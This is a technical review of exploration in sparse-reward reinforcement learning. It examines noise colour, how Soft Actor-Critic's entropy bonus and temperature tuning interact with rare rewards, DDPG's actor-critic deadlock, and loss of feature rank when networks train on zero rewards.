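Exploration that reaches further can also lead to more learning, and the clearest example is a task called Mountain Car. An underpowered car sits in a valley and must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. Reaching the top earns a reward of 100, and using the engine brings a small penalty at every step, so a car that never finds the top learns to sit still. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022), in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared uncorrelated Gaussian noise with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which drifts gradually from one value to the next. Without training,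 the two gave almost identical returns of −30.2 and −30.4. When they added the same noise to SAC and two related algorithms, DDPG and TD3, training succeeded with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise and failed with the Gaussian noise.

López, Ernst and colleagues later found a similar pattern across noise colours in *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026). They trained SAC on Mountain Car with ten random seeds per colour and scored each run by its average return over training. The scores below are in standard deviations from the mean of all runs.

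| Noise | Colour $\beta$ | SAC on Mountain Car | SAC on four mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | −1.70 | −0.15 |
| Blush | 0.5 | −0.49 | 0.42 |
| Rose | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Pink | 1 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Scheduled | 0.7 rising to 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Red | 2 | 0.79 | −1.14 |

Nobody recommends red noise for everything, because in the mazes, noise that keeps pushing in one direction tends to leave the agent stuck against a wall. Correlation isn't always enough on Mountain Car either. When López and colleagues used TD3 instead of SAC, every colour of noise from white to red did about equally badly, and only Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise did noticeably better.

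The scheduled noise in the table imitates a change seen in videos of four human infants, whose spontaneous movements became more correlated between 8 and 30 weeks of age. Across 12 environments and both algorithms, this noise had the highest average score and beat white noise in 56% of paired runs. That advantage is statistically significant but small, and the schedule was the single best option in only one of the 24 combinations of environment and algorithm.

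López and Cruz then tested schedules more widely. They trained SAC on four sparse-reward manipulation tasks with all 49 combinations of seven starting and seven final noise colours, plus one other exploration method, in 6,000 runs. Averaged over the tasks, 37 of the 48 alternatives to constant white noise learned significantly faster. Most of this gain came from the simplest task, moving the gripper to a given point, where pink noise raised the average success rate during training from 0.55 to 0.67. When the task was to push a block, two schedules did better than white noise and two did worse. When it was to pick up a block and place it somewhere, 15 schedules learned more slowly and none clearly helped, perhaps because correlated noise also holds the gripper open or shut for long stretches. When it was to rotate a block in a robotic hand, no schedule differed significantly from white noise.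 No schedule improved the success rate at the end of training, and the final colour had no measurable effect on learning.

These experiments probably understate what noise can do for finding a reward, because the agents also relabelled failed attempts as successes at reaching wherever they ended up. That gave them something to learn from even when they never reached the real goal. Other work also finds that the best colour depends on the task. *Colored Noise in PPO* (Hollenstein, Martius and Piater, 2023) tested PPO on 16 environments and found that mildly correlated noise, with a colour of 0.5, was the best single setting. Mountain Car did best at 1.25 and one maze at 2, while six environments did best with white noise. In the earlier study of SAC and related algorithms, Hollenstein and colleagues found that visiting a wider range of states was associated with worse performance in most of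 their environments. A walking robot, for example, gains little from visiting every position it can reach.

The combination lock shows why no colour of noise can be best for every task. If an agent generates ten presses by any random procedure that ignores the results, its chance of opening the lock, averaged over all 1,024 possible combinations, is exactly 1 in 1,024. Correlated noise raises the odds for combinations with long runs of the same button and lowers them for combinations that keep alternating. Rocking a car out of a valley or moving an arm across a table requires long runs of similar actions. Grasping a block requires the gripper to open and close at the right moments, which longer runs can hinder.

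## How the entropy bonus in Soft Actor-Critic competes with a rare reward

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) adds a bonus to the task reward for acting randomly. Haarnoja and colleagues argue that this objective makes the policy explore more widely while giving up on clearly unpromising options, and they report better exploration in practice. But random actions may not lead to new states, and when the task reward is rare, the bonus can far exceed it.

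### Random actions and new states

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, describe the usual argument for the bonus. The actor should be most random in states where it has had little training, so a critic that counts future entropy will draw the agent towards them. For this to work, entropy has to fall in familiar states. It does fall where the agent has learned that some actions are better than others, but before the first reward there is nothing of that kind to learn. The actor can be just as random in a state it has visited ten thousand times as in one it has never seen. (Some methods do train a policy to spread its visits over states, but that is a different objective.)

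In a two-button combination lock where a wrong press sends the agent back to the start, the agent can act equally randomly after pressing either button. The entropy bonus gives it no reason to prefer one button over the other, so it still has to guess.

If a wrong press ends the episode instead, the bonus is very useful. The agent collects it only while the episode lasts, so a correct press has a higher value even if the agent has never opened the lock. Without discounting, the policy with the most entropy makes every possible episode equally likely. A ten-state lock has only 11 possible episodes: a mistake in one of the ten states, or success. That policy would therefore open the lock in one episode out of 11, compared with one in 1,024 for random presses. This calculation assumes exact values, which a real critic won't have. Still, the bonus partly rewards the agent for keeping the episode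 going, which helps when mistakes end the episode and hurts when success ends it.

### The size and sign of the bonus

For a single action that is uniform on $[-1,1]$, the probability density is $\tfrac12$ and the entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. At a temperature of $\alpha = 0.2$, a common fixed setting, this is worth 0.14 per step. With a discount of 0.99, an agent that could collect it forever would get

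$$\frac{\alpha\mathcal{H}}{1-\gamma} = \frac{0.2\times0.693}{0.01} \approx 13.9$$

Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. One step from the goal, an agent with accurate values would avoid it, because finishing would be worth 1 and continuing would be worth about 13.7 in entropy bonuses. Finishing would be worth more only if the temperature fell below about 0.014. The entropies of independent action dimensions add up, so an arm with seven joints could collect up to 97 by never finishing.

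A time limit doesn't necessarily solve this. Yu and colleagues explain that the convention is to keep bootstrapping when an episode ends only because time ran out, so the critic estimates the last state's value as if the episode would continue.

The entropy bonus becomes a penalty when the actor's action distribution is narrow enough. A uniform distribution over an interval of width $w$ has entropy $\log w$, which is negative when $w$ is less than 1. Haarnoja and colleagues set the target entropy to −1 per action dimension, which corresponds to a uniform distribution over about 18% of the range from −1 to 1. With one action dimension and $\alpha$ still at 0.2, the bonus would then be −0.2 per step, and the agent would have a reason to end the episode as soon as possible. This helps if reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, but if falling over also ends it, a robot that has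 never found the goal has an incentive to fall.

The point where the entropy changes sign depends on the units of the actions. If an engineer rescales the same actions to run from −0.25 to 0.25, even a uniformly random policy has an entropy of −0.69.

Yu and colleagues call this effect reward inflation, whether the bonus is positive or negative. It arises because the critic's targets include the bonus at every step before the episode ends, but the value after the end is always zero. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every step would shift all values equally and leave the best policy unchanged.

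### SimpleChain and the walker that did the splits

To isolate the effect, Yu and colleagues built a task called SimpleChain, in which the agent starts at the left end of a row of five nodes. It gets a reward of −0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, which gives 0 and ends the episode. Each episode lasts at most 50 steps. The agent's action is a number between −1 and 1, and only values of at least 0.8 move it right. A uniformly random agent therefore moves right one time in ten and would need more than 9,000 steps on average to reach the end.

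At a temperature of 0.2, a random actor gets an entropy bonus of 0.14 per step, which turns the per-step penalty of 0.05 into a net gain of about 0.09, so wandering looks better than finishing. With the temperature fixed at this value, SAC made almost no progress, and its value estimates kept rising. With automatic temperature tuning, SAC eventually succeeded every time, but it learned more slowly than two modified versions, and its value estimates were far too high before they came down.

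The modified versions separate the two places where SAC uses entropy. SACLite keeps the entropy term in the actor's loss but removes it from the critic's target:

$$y_{\text{Lite}} = r + \gamma \min_i Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s',a')$$

SACZero keeps the bonus $b = -\alpha\log\pi(a'|s')$ in the target but subtracts its moving average $\bar b$, so that it averages about zero:

$$y_{\text{Zero}} = r + \gamma\Big(\min_i Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s',a') + b - \bar b\Big)$$

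Both versions did well even with a fixed temperature. All three methods used the same settings and nine random seeds each, so the difference is due to how they handled entropy in the critic. In another test, Yu and colleagues made the right-hand node an ordinary state where the agent could stay, so nothing ended the episode early. All three methods then learned to go there directly and stay, and the bonus gave SAC no visible advantage in exploration.

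The same problem appeared in a more realistic task, where a two-legged robot walks over random terrain. The robot earns up to 300 points, spread evenly along the route, and loses 100 if it falls. After about a million training steps, SAC's robot started doing the splits and staying in place, which kept it from falling and let it collect the entropy bonus until the episode reached its limit of 1,600 steps. The bonus had largely faded by about 1.2 million training steps, but at 2 million the robot was still struggling to improve. Agents trained with SACLite and SACZero soon abandoned the behaviour. The walker's reward is not sparse, so the bonus can compete even with frequent rewards if the temperature starts high, as it did here, at 1.

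Yu and colleagues also tested four robot-arm tasks in which the reward is −1 at every step until the arm achieves its goal, and 0 once it does. Achieving the goal doesn't end the episode, so a constant bonus should do no harm, but SAC did much worse than SACLite at pushing a box and at picking one up and placing it. The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that the average bonus changes during training, which gives the critic target values that keep changing. The other is that the bonus varies between states and attracts the agent to irrelevant ones. SACZero, which removes the drift in the average, did about as well as SACLite at pushing, which supports the first explanation, but worse at sliding a puck and at pick-and-place, which supports the second.

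The three methods performed about equally well on four standard locomotion tasks with frequent rewards. This would be expected if the bonus matters most when the task reward gives little guidance, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

### The temperature before the first reward

Automatic tuning lowers the temperature whenever the actor's entropy is above its target. In principle, this keeps the bonus from dominating, but the temperature falls even if the agent has found nothing to exploit.

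This happens because the tuning rule solves a constrained problem, in which Haarnoja and colleagues seek the policy with the highest return among those whose entropy is at least $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$. The temperature $\alpha$ is the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint. They set no upper limit on entropy because the policy with the highest return is normally deterministic, so they expect maximising return to push entropy down to the minimum. If every reward so far is zero, every policy appears equally good, and meeting the constraint doesn't reduce the estimated return. The multiplier should then be zero, so the rule lowers $\alpha$ towards zero.

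How fast the temperature falls depends on the implementation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many programs adjust $\log\alpha$ to keep the temperature positive. Haarnoja and colleagues use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0003. When the gradient keeps the same sign, Adam changes $\log\alpha$ by roughly the learning rate at each update, so $\alpha$ would fall from 1 to 0.01 in about 15,000 updates. A random agent may need much longer than that to find a distant reward.

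Lowering the temperature makes the actor less random only if the critic values some actions above others. If all the values were equal, the actor would stay as random as possible at any temperature above zero. But a neural network's values are never exactly equal, and the actor moves towards a distribution proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. Suppose the critic wrongly rates one action 0.01 above another. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the actor should choose it only about 5% more often. At $\alpha = 0.002$, it should choose it about 150 times as often. The temperature would keep falling until errors like this made the actor concentrate on a few actions and brought its entropy down to the target. The agent would then be exploring a narrow range of actions that the critic had wrongly rated higher.

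This account is derived from SAC's update rules, and the available measurements support only parts of it. The most direct evidence is in *MINT* (2026), where Han, Cho and colleagues changed how many observed rewards SAC's critic uses in its targets. In a sparse version of Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing itself upright, the temperature collapsed early in training, before the agent had received any reward, and the agent never learned the task. *MINT* does not isolate the cause.

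Their other sparse task, swinging up a pole on a cart, had the opposite outcome. With the temperature $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2, the actor stayed highly random and failed to learn. With automatic tuning, it found the reward and learned the task, and $\alpha$ later settled between 0.06 and 0.10. Lowering the temperature can help an agent find a reward that needs more controlled movements.

*Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor–Critic* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports the same kind of collapse in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The target entropy was 0.022, but the actor's entropy stopped falling at about 0.1, so the temperature kept decreasing exponentially. In another game, BattleZone, the actor could reach its target and the temperature did not collapse. Both games give regular rewards, so these results support the claim about the tuning rule but provide little evidence about what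 happens before the first reward. By contrast, *Meta-SAC* (Wang and Ni, 2020) found that the temperature levelled off early on four simulated walking and hopping tasks with frequent rewards. It also points out that Haarnoja and colleagues never explained why the target should be −1 per dimension, or whether that suits every task.

In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) provide some support for the last step, in which the critic steers the actor toward poor actions. They trained a simulated two-joint arm that earned 100 points each time its fingertip reached a goal and slowed down there, and nothing otherwise. When they stopped returning the arm to its starting position every 50 steps, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly. The arm often froze or stayed pressed against a joint limit.

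To find out why, they trained the actor on each part of its loss separately. With only the entropy term, it kept reaching goals. With only the critic's values, it got no reward in the second half of a 50,000-step run. The same happened when they replaced the learned critic with a fixed random network, so even a critic with no information about reward can stop the arm from exploring. When they used a new random network at every step, the arm kept exploring. The fixed-network experiment closely resembles the end of the derivation, where the temperature is near zero and the critic knows nothing about the task. In ordinary SAC, though, the critic does change, and in these experiments the learned critic may already have seen some rewards.

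Farrahi and Mahmood's remedy was to hold the temperature at a fixed level whenever the average reward over the last 100 steps was no better than over the 100 before. Before the first reward both averages are zero, so this rule stops the temperature from collapsing. The rule restored learning on the arm task and on a four-legged robot in a corridor when they also rescaled the critic's values and set the fixed level to 0.02. It also worked on a real robot arm, though they tried it there only once.

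### When entropy favours the wrong route

The entropy bonus can make an agent choose the wrong route even when it has already found the reward and its value estimates are accurate. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) demonstrates this with a two-step task. The agent first chooses a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. The agent then chooses a second number. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other number gives −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1. The best plan is to go to the good state and choose a number near zero.

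SAC values a state by its soft value, which includes the entropy available there. For an ideal policy this is $\alpha\log\int\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)\,da$. With $\alpha = 1$ and a discount of 0.99, the values of the first choice are

$$Q(\text{good}) = 0.99\,\log\big(0.2\,e^{1} + 1.8\,e^{-20}\big) \approx -0.603$$

$$Q(\text{bad}) = 0.99\,\log\big(2\,e^{-1}\big) \approx -0.304$$

The bad state has the higher value because the agent can act completely at random there without making things worse. In the good state it has to keep its actions within a tenth of their range, and the lost entropy outweighs the better reward. An ideal maximum-entropy policy would go to the bad state about 57% of the time. SAC did worse because its actor has to fit a single bell-shaped distribution to these values, and it centred that distribution on the wrong half of the range. PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran without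 an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state.

Lowering the temperature would correct this, but more data would not, since SAC has already converged on the policy that maximizes its objective. The good state has the higher soft value whenever $\alpha$ is below $2/\ln 10$, or about 0.87, so at 0.2 there is no trap in this task. Zhang and colleagues point out that scaling all the rewards by $\alpha$ brings the trap back at any temperature. The trap depends on the size of the reward relative to the temperature.

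The entropy bonus is especially likely to outweigh a reward at the end of a long, precise sequence of actions. If only a tenth of the action range keeps the agent on course, staying on course reduces the entropy bonus by at least $\alpha\ln 10$ per step, or 0.46 at a temperature of 0.2. Over three such steps the reduction is 1.38, which is more than a success reward of 1. Ignoring discounting, an equally long route with no reward and no need for precision would have the higher soft value.

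Zhang and colleagues also prove that such traps can be built into any environment with continuous actions. Adding states can make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original environment, while the ordinary optimal policy remains as good as before. The proof doesn't establish how often traps occur naturally.

In experiments with a fast-moving vehicle, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot, SAC did worse than PPO on all three. A second critic was also trained on SAC's data, but without the entropy bonus. When the vehicle was about to leave its track, SAC steered it further off. PPO steered it back, and the second critic gave the highest values to actions that would do the same. Where the two critics disagreed strongly, switching to the second improved SAC on the vehicle and the quadrotor. Automatic temperature tuning helped SAC on some tasks, but SAC still did not beat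 PPO.

This is good evidence that entropy caused at least some of the failures, since the second critic learned from the same experience. The vehicle and quadrotor received frequent rewards based on their distance from a moving target, so the experiments don't show how often entropy misleads SAC on sparse tasks. On those tasks, SAC may never collect the data a second critic would need to identify the right action.

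### Smoother optimisation and robustness

The distortion of values that misleads SAC on some tasks helps it on others. Yu and colleagues credit Ahmed and others (2019) with the argument that entropy smooths the optimisation landscape, making learning less likely to get stuck at a poor local solution. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. It earns reward for getting closer, gets 500 for reaching the goal and loses 200 for hitting the wall. PPO moved up to the wall and became less and less random there, so it stopped trying the actions that would have taken it around. SAC got past the wall, and it also beat PPO on a version of Acrobot with frequent rewards and on a one-legged hopping robot, where it tried a risky forward lean that later led to higher returns.

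This kind of smoothing helps when the agent receives rewards but would otherwise settle on a poor local optimum. If all the rewards are zero, the reward landscape is already flat, so smoothing has no effect on it.

The other main argument is that an agent trained to succeed while acting randomly should cope better with unexpected changes. Yu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Eysenbach and Levine that supports this with proofs and experiments for changes to the environment's dynamics and rewards. Yu and colleagues then tested whether the benefit depends on including entropy in the critic. They trained agents to cross an open square and added an L-shaped obstacle only for the test. Over 500 test episodes, the average return was 9.46 for SAC and 9.68 for SACLite, and the best possible return was about 10.3.

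On this task, the agent did not need the bonus in its critic to cope with the change. But both agents kept the entropy term in the actor's loss, and neither was compared with an agent that had no entropy term at all, so the test can't show how much entropy contributed to robustness. The terrain tests on the Minitaur robot have the same limitation. The reward was also frequent, since the agent earned it for every bit of progress towards the goal.

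Yu and colleagues recommend SACLite as the default, and their results are good evidence for this on tasks that end on success. They also found that starting SACLite at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1 hurt its performance on the walker's hardest terrain, so a strong entropy term in the actor can still help. But SACLite doesn't direct the agent to new states any more than SAC does, and its temperature can still collapse before the first reward. Until that reward, if failure also gives zero reward, its critic learns only from its own estimates.

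## What training on zero rewards does to the networks

An agent trains its networks even before it receives its first reward, but on targets that contain no information about the task. Those updates may leave the networks unable to learn from a reward when one arrives. Researchers have described two ways this can happen. The actor and critic can keep each other from changing (described in 2019), or the network can stop distinguishing between states (described in 2022). Both problems were found in algorithms other than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), and later work has changed how they are understood.

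### An actor and critic that stop moving

Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The Problem with DDPG*, studied DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method that preceded SAC. Its actor outputs a single action for each state instead of a distribution, and exploration comes from noise added to that action. If $\pi_\phi(s)$ is the actor's action, the update is

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta \sum_i \frac{\partial \pi_\phi(s_i)}{\partial\phi}^{\!\top} \nabla_a Q_\theta(s_i,a)\Big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s_i)}$$

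The actor therefore learns only from the slope of the critic at the action it currently outputs.

In their very simple test task, 1D-Toy, the agent starts at zero on a line and moves by up to 0.1 in either direction at each step. A step below zero earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends after 50 steps with no reward. To rule out poor exploration as the cause of any failures, Matheron and colleagues replaced the actor's choice with a uniformly random action 10% of the time, so every episode had at least a 5% chance of success on its first step, whatever the actor had learned. About 1% of 10,000 runs still failed after 100,000 steps.

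In the failed runs, the actor moved right by the full 0.1 from every state, even though the replay buffer contained successes. After each failed episode, the networks trained on 5,000 sampled transitions, about six of which had a reward. Runs that found their first reward earlier were more likely to learn the task. The first reward came within 50 steps in 63% of runs, and all of those learned the task. Of the runs that took longer to find one, 96% succeeded, and of those with no reward in the first 1,600 steps, 87% did.

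DDPG can go wrong before it receives any reward. Matheron and colleagues removed the reward altogether and trained DDPG on random transitions. Both networks' outputs started at zero, but changing a neural network's output at one point also changes it at others, so the critic's output fluctuated for a while before it settled. The actor followed these fluctuations and soon chose the largest possible move, either right or left, in every state.

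Suppose it ends up at the right-hand extreme. The critic then converges to the values of that policy, under which an action is worth something only if it reaches the reward directly:

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s+a<0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \pi(s) = 0.1$$

In one stored transition, noise moved the agent from 0.05 to 0. One more step left would earn the reward, so this move should be worth $\gamma$. But DDPG computes the target using the actor's next action, which is to go right, so the target is $0 + \gamma Q(0, \pi(0)) = \gamma Q(0, 0.1) = 0$. The target already equals the critic's estimate for this and every other transition, so the critic has no error left to correct. The critic is also flat at $a = 0.1$, so the actor has no slope to follow, and neither network can change again.

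This argument holds whichever transitions are in the buffer. Matheron and colleagues confirmed this by letting an optimal policy choose all the actions after 20,000 steps. Even with this ideal data, the stuck runs did not recover.

They also proved that the critic's target has this shape in any deterministic task with a sparse reward at the end. The value of an action under a fixed policy is then $\gamma^N r$, where $r$ is the final reward and $N$ is the number of steps the policy needs to reach it. Since $N$ is a whole number, a small change to the action usually leaves $N$ the same, so the true value is flat except at sudden jumps. Random disturbances in the environment would tend to smooth out the jumps, because a small change to the action would then change the probability of success.

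Taken literally, the theory predicts far more failures than occur. The actor drifts to the right in about half of all runs, but only one run in a hundred fails. Matheron and colleagues attribute the difference to the critic's neural network, which can't represent a sudden jump, so its values usually slope between the rewarded actions and the rest. The actor can follow that slope back to the rewarded actions. In a failed run they examined closely, the critic's values dipped between 0.1 and the rewarded actions, so the local slope kept the actor where it was.

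A harder test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a reward of 2 for every step above a certain speed and nothing otherwise. A good pre-trained policy took over in one episode out of 20, so the buffer always contained examples of success. DDPG did much better with these examples but still didn't solve the task. A variant called DDPG-argmax uses the critic to score 100 random actions and trains the actor towards the best of them. It did better than DDPG when neither had the pre-trained policy's examples, and adding them made no difference to it. This is good evidence that the actor's update was a bottleneck, but weaker evidence for the complete deadlock, since DDPG did improve with the examples. Matheron and colleagues also acknowledge that other problems may contribute in a task this complex.

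### How far Soft Actor-Critic's random actor escapes

SAC quickly reached a 100% success rate on 1D-Toy. Its critic's target uses a randomly sampled next action, which sometimes goes left even if the actor usually goes right, so value can spread to earlier states. Its actor also learns from the critic's slope at sampled actions, some of which may lie where the critic isn't flat.

How much this helps depends on how random the actor still is. Suppose actions run from −1 to 1, negative actions are worth 1 and the rest 0, and the actor's mean has drifted to 0.5. If we ignore the squashing function that keeps actions in range, an actor with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 16% chance of sampling a negative action. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance is about 3 in 10 million, and the average gradient moving the mean towards negative actions is about 33,000 times smaller. SAC's usual target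 entropy of −1 per action dimension corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09. A SAC actor whose entropy has fallen to the target before the first reward could therefore be almost as stuck as DDPG's.

1D-Toy doesn't test this case, because an untrained SAC actor moves left about half the time and so finds the reward within a few steps. Even DDPG always succeeded when the reward came that early.

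SAC also depends on the critic being imperfect. It differentiates the critic at each sampled action, so if the critic were an exact step function, every slope would be zero, however widely the samples spread. In practice the network approximates the step with a steep ramp, and the samples that land on the ramp supply the gradient. Fewer samples land on the ramp as the critic fits the step more sharply.

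One way around the problem is to use the critic's values instead of its slopes. If $w$ is standard Gaussian noise, the gradient of the average value around an action is

$$\nabla_a\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[Q(s,a+\sigma w)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[Q(s,a+\sigma w)\,w\big]$$

The right-hand side needs no derivative of $Q$, so the identity works even for a step function. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, build a version of DDPG on it and add the same noise to the critic's targets. They first show why slopes are unreliable, using a one-state task where only actions close to 0.5 earn a reward. Ordinary DDPG learned a critic with irregular bumps across the range of actions, while their version learned a more orderly one. Their version also clearly outperformed DDPG on most of the standard control tasks whose rewards they had converted into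 discrete steps. The small $\sigma$ of the earlier example would still be a problem, because the formula can't use a reward that the noise never reaches.

Perrin-Gilbert (2024), in *AFU*, points out that SAC's entropy term can also help where the critic is flat, by widening the actor's distribution until it includes actions where the critic has a useful slope. This works only while the temperature is high enough for the entropy term to outweigh small errors in the critic, and the temperature can collapse before the agent receives its first reward.

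Perrin-Gilbert also shows that SAC can get trapped even when the critic is accurate and the data are plentiful. In his one-step task, actions range from −1 to 1. Any action below −0.6 gives a reward of 0, and any other action $a$ gives a reward of $5 - 100\,(a-0.1)^2$.

The best action is 0.1, which earns 5, but most actions to the right of −0.6 do very badly. A uniformly random action to the right of −0.6 earns −17 on average, compared with 0 for any action to the left. While the actor is still very random, it therefore gets more reward by shifting left. Later its distribution becomes narrow enough to concentrate on 0.1, but by then the steep drop in value at −0.6 keeps it from moving back to the right. SAC settled on the left, even though its critic had learned the reward function almost perfectly. When Perrin-Gilbert fixed the centre of the actor's distribution at 0, the actor's loss was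 much lower, which confirms that SAC had stopped at a poor local optimum.

His remedy trains a separate estimate of the best action from the buffer and removes any part of the critic's slope that points away from it. This solved the task but made no significant difference on seven standard simulated control tasks. He suggests this may be because such traps are rare there. Those tasks mostly reward small improvements, so the results are little evidence of how common the traps are under sparse rewards.

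The squashing function may be another reason a drifted actor gets stuck. SAC passes its Gaussian sample through a tanh, which multiplies the critic's slope by $1-a^2$, so an actor at 0.99 receives only 2% of it. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, tested the effect of this weakening on a task where the best actions are always at the limits. Plain SAC scored −31.6, close to the optimum of −30.3. Adding the missing gradient back pushed the actor to the limits almost constantly and lowered the score to −195.5. The weakened slope evidently didn't stop SAC from reaching extreme actions when they were right. The test doesn't show whether it delays SAC's return from extreme actions that are wrong, which is what matters for the deadlock.

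Random actors can also fall back into a region of zero reward after they have learned to avoid it. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in a series of auctions where bids below 5 always lost and earned nothing. The best bids were just above that threshold, so learning moved the agents' bids towards it, and a single update that was too large pushed them below it. At one learning rate, all three runs of an actor-critic method improved substantially and then dropped to nearly zero reward for the rest of training. Shortly before one of these collapses, the critic's estimates of later rewards were wrong enough to rank losing bids above winning ones. When the size of each update was limited, a simpler method without a critic kept a high reward in every run, but some actor-critic runs still collapsed. Neither algorithm was SAC, and three runs per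 setting is a small sample, but the experiment shows that randomness alone is not enough to prevent collapse.

### Losing the ability to tell states apart

The deadlock doesn't require any damage to the networks themselves. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, looked at a different problem, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new. They call this capacity loss. (Later papers usually speak of a loss of plasticity.)

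Networks can lose their ability to fit new targets even without reinforcement learning. In one experiment, researchers trained small networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network, and replaced those targets with new random ones 30 times. With the same training budget each time, the networks fitted the later targets less and less well, except those with around a million parameters, which improved. A value-learning agent faces a similar sequence of targets, because its targets change whenever its estimates or its policy change.

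To see how capacity loss affects the agent, consider the last hidden layer of its network. The outputs of this layer are called features, and each Q-value is a weighted sum of them. If two states have identical features, no change to the final weights can give them different values. Lyle and colleagues measure how many independent distinctions the features allow. They take $n$ states from the replay buffer, put the features of each state in one row of a matrix $F$, and count the singular values above a cut-off:

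$$\hat\rho = \Big|\Big\{\sigma \in \text{SVD}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}F\Big) : \sigma > \varepsilon\Big\}\Big|$$

Singular values give the strength of each independent pattern in the matrix. The feature rank is the number of singular values above $\varepsilon$. In most of the experiments, $n$ was 5,000 and $\varepsilon$ was 0.01. For a ten-state combination lock, a feature rank of ten would let the final weights assign any value to any state, while a rank of one would allow only one fixed pattern of values, scaled up or down.

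Training on zeros lowers the rank because the easiest way to predict zero everywhere is often to make the features themselves zero. Lyle and colleagues prove this for an idealised network with infinitely many outputs, all trained on the same targets, whose final weights are random and fixed. If $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states and every reward is zero, then

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = -(I-\gamma P)F, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F(t) = e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}F(0) \to 0$$

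The equation also implies that the features become the same for every state long before they vanish. A pattern that is the same in every state shrinks at a rate of $1-\gamma$, or 0.01 for a discount of 0.99. If a pattern differs between states and one step of the policy halves it on average, it shrinks at a rate of $1 - 0.99\times0.5 = 0.505$. By the time the uniform pattern has halved, the other has shrunk by a factor of more than $10^{15}$.

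A real network doesn't have to follow this path. If it has one output and adjustable final weights, it can predict zero by shrinking those weights without changing the features. Having many outputs makes this harder, because training them tends to change every dimension of the features. Lyle and colleagues add that ReLUs, a common type of hidden unit, output zero for any negative input and then pass no gradient back. If training pushes a ReLU's input below zero for every state, the unit can stay inactive permanently.

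In their main comparison, they trained three variants of Q-learning on two Atari games, with three runs per variant on each game. Montezuma's Revenge requires a long sequence of correct moves before the first points, while Pong gives a reward whenever either side scores. The feature rank was higher in Pong, and it fell steadily only where rewards were sparse. As the theory would suggest, the largest collapse was in QR-DQN, which has many outputs because it predicts a range of possible returns. A variant that also had to predict random signals kept a higher rank in Montezuma's Revenge and scored better there, though such extra tasks can slow learning in games with frequent rewards.

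Lyle and colleagues also made Pong sparser by removing the penalty for losing a point. In one run the features collapsed, and the agent made no progress until their rank recovered. Across the harder Atari games, agents with a low feature rank scored less than half as much as an average human, while those with a high rank tended to score more. They conclude from these results that an agent needs a sufficiently high feature rank to make progress. A high rank isn't enough, since many agents that had one still failed for other reasons, such as poor exploration. The evidence that it is necessary is mostly correlational, and progress may itself raise the rank, because an agent that finds more rewards has more varied targets to fit.

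An intervention gives stronger evidence. Initial Feature Regularization, or InFeR, adds $k$ extra outputs $g_i$ to the network and penalises them for moving away from a scaled-up copy of their initial values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InFeR}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(g_i(x;\theta) - \beta\,g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the initial parameters, and the main experiments used $k = 10$ and $\beta = 100$. The extra outputs are unrelated to the task, but the network can reproduce them only if its features still distinguish between states.

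In Montezuma's Revenge, a plain double DQN agent with epsilon-greedy exploration scored zero throughout 200 million frames of training. With InFeR, the same agent overtook Rainbow, a stronger algorithm with more sophisticated exploration, in the last 40 million frames. Adding InFeR to Rainbow substantially improved its score in this game and produced a net improvement across 57 Atari games. Scores fell in some games, including Asteroids, but doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed most of those declines. Supplying the final layer with random features from a separate network didn't help, so InFeR must work by changing how the whole network learns.

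Lyle and colleagues take the result in Montezuma's Revenge as a sign that poor exploration isn't the only reason agents fail at the game. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't fully separate finding rewards from learning from them. An agent that scores zero throughout may have had no rewards to learn from, in which case InFeR must also have changed where the agent went. This could be because a collapsed network prefers the same action in every state, while a network with distinct features varies its choices. Whatever the reason, the state of the network affects exploration as well as learning.

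Capacity loss may also affect transfer. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, links subtler forms of it to memorisation, because the targets early in training have little structure and a network that fits them learns to treat each state separately. She proposes addressing this with distillation, which trains a fresh network to copy the finished one.

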